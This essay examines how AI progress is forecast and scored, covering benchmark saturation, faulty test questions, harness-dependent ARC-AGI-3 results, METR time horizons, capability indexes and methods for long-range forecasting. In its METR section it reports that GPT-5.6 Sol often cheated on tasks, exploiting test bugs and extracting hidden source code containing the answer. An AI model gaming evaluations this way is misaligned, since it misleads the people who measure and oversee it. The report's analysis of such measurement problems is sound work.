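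Brooks had predicted that driverless taxis would operate in fewer than 50 of the 100 largest American cities until at least 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared this correct in mid-2026, a year and a half before the deadline. Waymo, the leading company, had served five major cities in 2025 and planned to serve ten in 2026. To reach 50 before 2028, it would then have needed to expand fivefold in 2027.

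Brooks also thinks these taxis fall short of the original promise, because people still help the cars remotely. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks uses the grade "hemming and hawing" for events that seem to have happened but, in his view, not as promised. On the 50-city question he relaxed his definition to accept cars with remote help, which made his prediction easier to disprove.

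He has kept up his scorecard with admirable persistence, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of his predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. They remain correct if the event is decades late or never happens, much as a forecast of "no tornado" is nearly always right. He gives no probabilities, and he scores the predictions himself. He took more risk when he predicted that the "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Large language models won general acceptance in 2023, although he admits he had no idea that they would be the next big thing.

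### One shared miss or many

The XPT, the 2022 milestones and the early results for 2026 all suggest that careful forecasters underestimate AI progress. Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that AI abilities improve together. If so, these underestimates may be a single mistake counted many times, and forecasters won't necessarily keep making it.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that the errors on n questions all have variance s² and that any two of them have correlation r. The variance of the average error is then s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. With m independent questions it would be s² ÷ m. The two are equal when:

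m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

So m is the number of independent questions that would tell us as much about the forecaster's average error. For 20 questions with a correlation of 0.5, it is 20 ÷ 10.5, or about two. Asking more questions barely helps:

| Correlation between errors | 20 questions are worth | 1,000 questions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
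| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration. The true figure affects whether the XPT results are strong evidence of poor forecasting or could easily be bad luck. Suppose the XPT percentages are the chances that each group gave to progress at least as fast as actually occurred. A well-calibrated forecaster's percentages would average 50% in the long run. If her four errors were independent, she would average the superforecasters' 9.7% or less only about once in a thousand times. If the errors were perfectly correlated, she would do so about one time in ten. For the experts' 24.6%, the chance rises from one in 25 to one in four.

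These forecasts contain many more underestimates than separate surprises, because some of the same advances are counted more than once. Both Steinhardt's contest and the XPT included MATH and MMLU, and ChatGPT alone accounts for five of the nine milestones that were reached earlier than the 2022 survey predicted.

However, a shared surprise is a weaker excuse the second time. The XPT was still running when Minerva's MATH result came out, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again, but the group's final forecasts were still too low. If the only problem had been bad luck in 2022, some later forecasts should have been too high and others too low. The AI Digest entrants' 2025 benchmark forecasts did miss in both directions, which is some evidence that people can stop underestimating progress.

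Some mistakes were also visible at the time, because they came from not knowing what AI could already do. Some researchers predicted that AI would win at poker in 2027, although it had already done so. In the summer of 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, but Steinhardt pointed out then that combining two published methods should already give 74.2%. In the first stage of the XPT, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva had already reached 50% or was about to.

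### Base rates and trends

Other experts blame the superforecasters' habit of starting from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. This approach might fail for the Millennium Problems, seven mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000. Mathematicians have solved one since, so the base rate for anyone solving any of them is roughly 4% a year, close to the 5% chance that forecasters gave AI in 2026. But that rate comes from a period when AI could not do research mathematics. By August 2026, several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad. Four years earlier, the XPT's forecasters had thought an AI gold medal there was very unlikely.

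Someone who follows trends would have noticed this improvement, but to forecast a solution to a Millennium Problem, they would also have needed to know how good at mathematics an AI must be to solve one. That can't be read from a trend in test scores. Extrapolation works best for predicting the same quantity the trend tracks, such as next year's score on the same test.

Extrapolating past trends has a mixed record. Assuming that trends would continue did better than individual participants in the XPT, and ignoring the trend was one cause of the forecasting error on Cybench. But extending the past growth of AI companies' revenue gave a figure that was far too low, as did extending METR's trend of time horizons doubling every 207 days. Extrapolation misses any change in the rate of growth, and AI progress has sped up more than once since 2021.

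Choosing a better base rate could also have helped. Forecasters were misled by how slowly most things in the world change, which is a poor guide to progress on new AI tests. On LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, AI systems went from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year. Forecasters who had collected several such histories in 2021 would have known that a low first score is weak evidence of slow progress, and might have predicted a wider range of scores on MATH.

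Moving every forecast in the same direction can correct some errors while making others worse. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that instructing an AI forecaster to assume fast progress makes it raise its estimates on all AI questions without working out what fast progress would imply for each. A human who raised every estimate this way would have been more accurate on MATH, MMLU and revenue, but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified and public concern about technology.

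## Whether there are stable quantities to forecast

Scoring a forecast for 2030 requires measuring, in 2030, the quantity the forecaster had in mind. Meteorologists can do this because a degree will mean the same in ten years as it does now. The threshold for AGI is too unclear to measure, so AI forecasters mostly predict benchmark scores. But a benchmark may become too easy before the forecast falls due, or turn out to contain errors, and the same model can get very different scores depending on how the test is run. These problems can make a forecaster look good or bad for reasons that have little to do with AI progress.

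### Benchmarks that run out

The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for 2035, because nobody has yet built tests hard enough for that year's AI. Scores on old tests do little to help predict scores on new ones. Someone with a chart of speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have guessed the scores for 2015, but not that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

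Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics test, reached the ceiling 14 months after its launch. The best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes as the most the test can measure.

Some forecasts remain useful after a benchmark saturates. For example, anyone can still score a 2025 prediction that AI would pass 50% on Tier 4 by the end of 2026. But a question about the top score in 2028 is now nearly useless. Suppose one forecaster expects the AI of 2028 to be slightly better at mathematics than Astra, and another expects it to be vastly better. Both should predict a score of about 99%, so the result cannot show which of them was right.

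AI companies also stop reporting tests that no longer make their models look good or distinguish between them. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz lists nine tests from the graphs OpenAI published when it launched GPT-6.2 in November 2026. None of them was among the five benchmarks in AI Digest's survey for 2025. Eight had version numbers, from Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 to version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and one was internal to OpenAI.

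### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems that human annotators had screened for errors. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed and reported that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer might have scored only about 84%.

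The median forecast in AI Digest's survey was 88%, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because other analyses had estimated that only 5–10% of the problems had errors. It also found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, more than the 84% that seems possible given the audit. But a solution can pass a faulty check by happening to meet its requirements, and OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. The survey's entrants may have overestimated AI or made a reasonable forecast about a faulty test.

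Epoch AI updated its FrontierMath benchmark in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of the problems. The update left 43 problems in Tier 4, down from 50. The survey's FrontierMath forecast of 40% had nearly matched the result of 40.7%, but that result came from the uncorrected problems. Nobody can tell from these two figures how close the forecast would have been on the corrected ones.

### One model, two official scores

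Even a test without faulty questions can give two answers to a forecasting question. One example is "Will a model score above 80% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026?" ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for Astra on two official harnesses (the software that connects a model to the test).

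On the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra on both, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
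| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The answer to the question is no by the first column and yes by the second. A forecaster who had said 30% would get a Brier score of 0.09 if the answer were no and 0.49 if it were yes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better on the adapter with no reasoning than on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

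Both scores are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare all models under the same conditions, and the adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. But after Astra's launch many outlets, including TNW, misleadingly compared its 99.9% with the adapter to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large gain.

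In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compared its own harness with a single "official harness". Even a careful question writer might have named the official leaderboard that month without specifying a harness, and the leaderboard now lists results from both harnesses.

### The ceiling of METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon was meant to outlast individual benchmarks, since task length has no upper limit. But METR needs tasks that the best models fail, and it has very few. In March, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, the shortest taking one second and the longest between 20 and 30 hours. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

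Measuring how long people take on long tasks is expensive, because METR has to find skilled people and pay them for days of work. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that METR more often has to guess how long the longest tasks take people. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI reports that METR's staff have urged people not to treat such results as exact.

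The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol in June was worse, because the model often cheated. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
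| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. If her forecast were scored on Sol's result, the outcome would fall below that range under METR's usual rule and above it if the cheating attempts were discarded.

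METR has also revised its past estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The ratio between GPT-5's horizon and GPT-4's grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the version, though none of the models had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A forecaster who had predicted that progress would speed up could have scored better because of this revision alone.

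The unit of measurement may also be inconsistent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a steady pace would seem to improve quickly over the first range and then slow down.

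METR released newer measurements in November, using much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations for METR's staff to judge, and the staff found none of them useful. Such tasks should take longer to saturate, but METR can no longer score them automatically, so the result depends partly on who judges them.

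### Joining many tests into one index

One remedy is to combine benchmarks, so that new ones can take over as old ones saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a method from educational testing. Epoch AI assumes that every model has one level of capability, and that every benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise as capability increases:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

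A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI looks for the set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fits all the scores it has. Models that have taken both an old test and a new one connect the two. Here is an invented example with two tests, each with a slope of 1:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
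| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C | Not taken | 50% | 4 |

If the easy test has difficulty 0, then A's capability is 0 and B's is 2. B scored 12% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 2 above B's capability, or 4. C scored 50% on the hard test, so C's capability is also 4. A and C are now on one scale, although they never took the same test.

The example also shows why past values shift. Suppose someone finds faulty questions in the hard test, and B's corrected score is 27% while C's stays at 50%. The hard test's difficulty drops to 3, and C's capability drops with it, although C's score is the same. Epoch AI can also shift past values by adding a benchmark or model. The shifts can be small: OpenAI's o1 is at 142.3 in one edition of Epoch AI's tables and 142.7 in a later one. That difference is about ten days of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. It would affect only a question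 with a threshold between the two values, and the question writer can prevent this by specifying which edition to use.

A more serious problem is that several indexes share the name or the method. Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which METR used in its study of the company, according to The Indian Express, and OpenAI has another. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives OpenAI's own rate as 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 14 points a year since late 2024. The periods differ, so the difference between indexes may not explain the whole gap, but anyone writing a question about "the ECI" still has to specify which index they mean.

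An index also misses any ability that none of its tests measure. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. If every benchmark in an index leaves out judgement, adding more benchmarks of the same kind will not make the index measure it.

### Hidden and renewed tests

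Developers can train a model on the questions in a public test, deliberately or by accident. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some questions secret, replacing questions every month, or having software generate new ones each time a model takes the test.

Keeping test questions private helps prevent models from memorising the answers, but it also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. Epoch AI keeps most FrontierMath problems private, and errors in the benchmark lasted until the 2026 update. Private tests can also saturate, as when Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 games outside the public set. Replacing the questions every month keeps a test fresh, but if scores rise from 40% in May to 50% in June, either the models improved or June's questions were easier. The organisers can tell which only by also giving June's questions to older models, which companies may have withdrawn by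 then. Questions generated by a program are easier to keep at a constant difficulty, but this works only for problems that a program can both write and mark.

### Measures from outside the test

Revenue has no ceiling, and investors will want to know it for as long as AI companies exist, but it still needs a precise definition. The AI Digest survey asked for three companies' annualised revenue, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If annualised revenue grew at a steady percentage rate from $6.4 billion to the final $30.4 billion, the companies took in about $15 billion over 2025, and the median forecast of $16 billion would have been nearly right for the yearly total. Epoch AI doubts that many entrants confused the two. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the yearly total, but 22 were too vague to tell.

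Researchers can easily ask companies about AI adoption in the same words for decades. But a company that drafts the occasional email with a chatbot counts as a user, just like one that has automated a whole department. The share of companies using AI also can't exceed 100%, and it could reach that limit long before AI's effects stop growing.

A more direct measure is how often AI succeeds at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that staff needed done, rather than tasks invented for a test. From March to October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

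But OpenAI acknowledges that staff may change which tasks they hand over as the agents improve. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If staff gave agents equal numbers of these two tasks, the overall rate would be 52%. If they then switched to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would rise to 68% even if the agents had not improved. Staff could also hand over harder work as they came to trust the agents, which would hide real progress. Calculating the overall rate for a fixed mix of task types would correct for part of this, though tasks of the same type can also get harder.

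AI can perform very differently on benchmarks and in real work. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates of METR's horizon from capability indexes are 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Much of the rest may come from the choice of tasks. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original tasks could all be scored automatically and involved no other agents, and that few required careful use of a limited resource. Forecasters could predict AI's horizon on benchmarks or in real work, but a good record on one would be little evidence of skill at predicting the other.

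### Rules that fix the conditions

A question writer can remove much of the ambiguity by stating the test conditions. The ARC-AGI-3 question could have read: "Will any model score above 80% on the Semi-Private set of ARC-AGI-3, on the Standard harness as of 1 July 2026, at any level of reasoning effort, in a result that ARC Prize publishes by 30 September 2026?" With that wording, Astra's score of 62.7% would have resolved the question as no, unless another model scored above 80%.

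The rules should also cover incomplete and corrected results. The score of 1.13 that settled the survey's RE-Bench question came from a model that had attempted only five of the seven tasks, and two newer models that might have beaten it had not been tested. The OSWorld result changed after Epoch AI had published its review. A rule can set a date after which corrections no longer count, which keeps the record stable but means that forecasts are sometimes scored against a figure known to be wrong.

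Precise rules for resolving a forecasting question work best over a year or two. Someone writing a question about 2035 cannot specify a test harness that does not exist yet, and if they specify one from 2026, the answer may no longer interest anyone. They can instead specify how someone will choose a successor test, but forecasters then have to predict that choice as well as AI progress.

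## Whether accuracy over months carries over to decades

Almost every AI forecast that has been scored covered a few months or a few years, and political forecasting is little different. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, for example, covered one to six months (Muehlhauser 2019, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*). A median date of 2050 for AGI is 24 years away, about a hundred times further ahead than a three-month forecast. Anyone who trusts a superforecaster's date because of her record is assuming that her skill at three months carries over to that range. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), participants' accuracy on the early questions was unrelated to their views about 2100, so the assumption needs other evidence.

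### Why old forecasts teach so little

Testing new ten-year forecasts takes ten years, so Luke Muehlhauser, writing for Open Philanthropy, tried to score long-range forecasts that people had made decades earlier.

Many long-range predictions were too vague to judge. Someone predicted in 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate forecasts had to be to count as reliable. Another prediction from that year was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. This came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

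Precise forecasts were also hard to check. One forecast, made in 1980, was that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000. They also had to decide what counts as a city.

Hardly any of the old forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Muehlhauser could seldom compare their forecasts with a baseline either. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known long-range studies went back to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard. He commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but found it difficult to learn from too.

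He therefore reaches no verdict on long-range forecasting. But his review weakens the usual arguments on both sides, which mostly rest on a few famous successes or failures. Today's AI surveys avoid some of the old faults by asking for probabilities and defining the event. However, respondents who expect nobody to check their answers in 2045 have the same weak incentive to be accurate as respondents had in 1964.

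### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

One set of old forecasts avoids most of these problems. During his Expert Political Judgment project, Philip Tetlock asked some participants for probabilities over 5, 10 and 25 years, and all of those periods had ended by 2022. Tetlock had expected little accuracy at long range, and Muehlhauser quotes him as saying there was no evidence that forecasters could predict anything ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

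Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts on two subjects that change slowly. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers left out candidates that were too easy to predict, such as Iceland building a bomb. They counted 15 participants as experts on nuclear weapons and nine as experts on borders. The rest were well-educated generalists.

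The table gives their Brier scores:

| Subject and range | Share of events that happened | "No change" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
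| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate column shows the score a person would have earned by using the true overall frequency as the forecast for every candidate. This baseline is demanding because nobody could have known that frequency in advance, yet the nuclear experts beat it comfortably at 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test a weapon and 9% to the others, compared with 52% and 13% from non-experts. On borders, the experts did no better than non-experts.

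Forecast errors grew with the time horizon, partly because more of the events happen in 25 years than in five, and rare events are easier to score well on. Skill measured against the base rate fell from about 0.67 at ten years to 0.50 at 25 for the nuclear experts, and from about 0.36 to 0.12 for the border experts. These figures are rough because the published scores have only two decimal places. Averaging several people's forecasts helped most at 25 years.

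The study is some evidence that skill carries over. The nuclear experts were slightly ahead at five years and still ahead at 25, while the border experts had no lead at either range. But the study compares only two subjects, and the nuclear experts' five-year lead depends on a single event, Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests.

Rare events are a problem throughout because they leave few cases to test forecasts against. The 25-year nuclear results depend on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year, so even these three cases were not independent.

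Tetlock and colleagues admit that they favored the forecasters by asking fairly easy questions in a calm period of history. But the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country and used a scale with no options between 0% and 10%. They might have done better with more time and a finer scale.

The researchers also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had built a nuclear bomb, the experts' lead would have grown slightly. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have done worse than the generalists on that question, because they had put its probability at 5% and the generalists had put it at 13%. A good long-term record can therefore include a bad estimate of a disaster that happened not to occur.

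Even where skill carries over, it helps settle a distant question only if skilled and unskilled people answer it differently. For nuclear war over the next century, the experts' average was 40% and the generalists' 42%, so knowing which group was more accurate up to 2022 gives no reason to raise or lower the estimate for 2097.

### How far this applies to AI

Tetlock and colleagues chose to study forecasts about countries' nuclear status and borders because these change slowly. They expect accuracy to decay faster where the frequency of events is unstable, and the pace of AI progress has changed more than once since 2021. Their result shows that skilful forecasting 25 years ahead is possible, but AI is close to the least favourable subject for it.

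Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues more optimistically that some distant questions may involve less chance than tomorrow's football match. Sports leagues try hard to keep teams evenly matched so that nobody knows who will win. Whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 may instead depend largely on facts about AI and economics that a brilliant enough forecaster could work out now. This may be true, although a war or a deliberate slowdown could change the answer. It also doesn't much help forecasters who disagree about what those facts are.

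Some mistakes in long-range forecasts are visible at once, without any waiting. If an event has the same chance f in every period, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

An event with a 20% chance in each five-year period has a 36% chance over ten years and 67% over 25. In Tetlock's data, most people who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts for longer periods by less than this arithmetic requires. The nuclear experts followed it most closely, which suggests that coherent forecasters are also accurate, but across both subjects experts and non-experts did not differ significantly in how closely they followed it.

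The formula needs care with AI timelines because it is based on a constant yearly chance of AGI, which few forecasters expect. A forecaster may reasonably think the chance will rise as computing power grows. The consistency check works best on plain contradictions, such as the different answers AI Impacts gets when it asks for years instead of probabilities. Removing a contradiction makes a forecast usable, but the forecast may still be wrong by decades.

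### Paying forecasters to predict one another

It takes about 100 questions to distinguish good forecasters from lucky ones, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* from Telling the Future. Nobody can build a record like that on questions that resolve in 25 years. Reciprocal scoring uses other people's judgement in place of the missing outcome. Organisers recruit forecasters with good records, split them into two groups that cannot communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

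The idea is that a forecaster who expects the others to research the question carefully will do best by researching it carefully herself. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this on 1,284 people recruited online. In early June 2021 the participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures, share prices and the oil price. The researchers assigned them at random to three conditions:

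| Condition | Who could win $100 | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring | The five closest to the outcomes | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | The five closest to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Control | Five people drawn at random | −0.34 |

The error figures are in standard deviations from the control group's mean, and lower is better. Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on this measure, and both beat the control. On a second measure, which also counted the participants' ranges, reciprocal scoring was slightly worse than ordinary scoring. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

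The experiment shows that people make an effort when their pay depends on matching skilled forecasters. It is weaker evidence about distant questions, because all the outcomes were less than a month away and the 17 superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing for an accuracy prize. Participants therefore had good reason to think the panel was trying to be accurate. If two groups forecast AGI and each is paid only for matching the other, neither has the same reason to think the other is trying to be accurate. The paper's better-known forecasts, of how Covid-19 policies would affect deaths, come from a separate study in which nobody could observe what would have happened under each policy.

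Karger and colleagues discuss several ways the method could fail. In one, everyone submits the same lazy answer, such as zero deaths from pandemics in the next century, and wins by agreeing. Their solution requires at least one forecaster whom the others know to be conscientious, and everyone must believe that careful research leads to the same answer. The second condition fails in AI forecasting, because careful people predict dates decades apart.

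A forecaster may also know something the other group does not. The researchers reply that in a large group somebody will probably find it. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But an employee who has seen an unreleased AI model knows something the other group cannot find by searching, and the scoring gives her a reason to ignore it.

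The greatest danger is an error that both groups share. The XPT's superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance to AI's gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Suppose a participant had believed 40%, and that the organisers had scored her against a second group whose median was also 2.3%:

| Her answer | Squared distance from the other group | Brier score after the event |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0 | 0.95 |
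| 40% | 0.14 | 0.36 |

Reciprocal scoring assumes that each person's information is, on average, centred on the truth, so that individual errors cancel out. When a whole community leans the same way, the method can pay a forecaster to give a much worse forecast, and adding forecasters or raising prizes only brings the answers closer to the shared mistake. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose the method for long-range scenarios in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, but accept that the gains might be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

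### Near events that bear on distant ones

Another approach is to look for near-term events that should change people's long-term forecasts, like the cruxes in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They asked each person for events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change their estimate of the chance that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. The answers yielded 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of extinction by 2100 if the event did or did not happen.

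The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is based on how much the answer should change a forecaster's estimate on average. Questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. One of the best was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would do something like freezing the assets of 1% of the population for over a year. It scored 3.55% of the highest possible value, while the best of the popular questions scored 0.28%.

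The comparison was easy to win, because nobody had chosen the popular questions for what they reveal about extinction, and 3.55% is still very little. The bigger uncertainty is whether people will change their minds as they say they will. A forecaster can sincerely say that an event would double her estimate, then find reasons to dismiss the event when it happens. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as the questions begin to resolve in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened to public forecasting the long-term question, four of the nearer-term questions and four conditional pairs.

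An outsider who has no view of her own can use the same method to choose between camps. Suppose one camp gives a 2027 milestone a 60% chance and a rival camp gives it 20%, and she starts with even odds on which camp understands AI better. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply her confidence in each camp by the probability it gave to what happened, and then rescale so that the two add up to 100%:

| Result | First camp gave | Second camp gave | Her confidence in the first camp |
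|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone arrives | 60% | 20% | 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10) = 75% |
| Milestone does not arrive | 40% | 80% | 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.40) = 33% |

Suppose the first camp gives AGI by 2040 an 80% chance, the second gives it 20%, and neither changes its mind. Her own forecast for 2040 starts at 50%. It rises to 65% if the milestone arrives and falls to 40% if it doesn't, an average change of 12 points. An event that would change her forecast much more can be less useful if it almost certainly won't happen. If she gives an event a 1% chance of happening by 2027, and it would raise her forecast for 2040 to 99%, the average change is about one point.

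This calculation compares only the camps included in it. If both misunderstand AI, the 75% reflects only which of them was less wrong about 2027. Adding a third camp shows how much the result depends on which camps are included. Suppose this camp also gives the milestone a 60% chance but gives AGI by 2040 only 20%, because it expects a later obstacle. If the outsider starts with equal confidence in all three camps, their forecast for AGI by 2040 is 40%, and it rises only to 46% when the milestone arrives. The milestone is no help in choosing between the first and third camps, because both gave it the same probability and disagree about what happens afterwards.

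Tetlock and colleagues want rival schools to stake their reputations on commitments made before the evidence arrives. Each school would state how likely it thinks various results are and how far each result would change its mind. Reviewers would mark down any school that later refused to change its mind as promised without giving a reason that others could test. The arithmetic is simple once a school has made these commitments, but most schools in AI forecasting have not yet done so.

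### Hindcasts by models trained on old text

A developer could train an AI model only on text from before a certain date, ask it about the following decades, and score its answers immediately. Astral Codex Ten describes this as the dream experiment for long-range forecasting, since the 25-year study covers only humans.

The developers of Talkie, an early model of this kind, trained it on English text published before 1931. According to Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?*, they then measured the "surprise" of about 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. A description's surprise is higher when the model assigns it a lower probability.

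That is not yet a forecast. A sentence may be surprising because of its vocabulary rather than the event it describes. Every event on the list also happened, so a model that assigned high probability to everything would look accurate. A proper test needs questions with fixed rules and dates, including many about events that never occurred.

With such questions, researchers could measure how quickly accuracy falls between one-year and 25-year forecasts, using thousands of questions instead of a few dozen. They could also test many forecasting methods to see whether those that work best at short range still work best at long range, which AI forecasters need to know.

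Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is difficult. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026* gives examples: a 1925 book may carry a preface from a 1960 edition, library catalogues sometimes have the wrong date, and editors add footnotes to old texts. Even a few such passages could reveal the outcome of a war. Telling an ordinary model to pretend that it is 1930 is no substitute, because the model still has its knowledge of later events.

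Later knowledge can also enter through the questions. Asking a model trained only on text up to 1930 whether any country will build an atomic bomb by 1950 reveals that such a bomb is worth considering. One remedy would be to draw questions from debates of the time.

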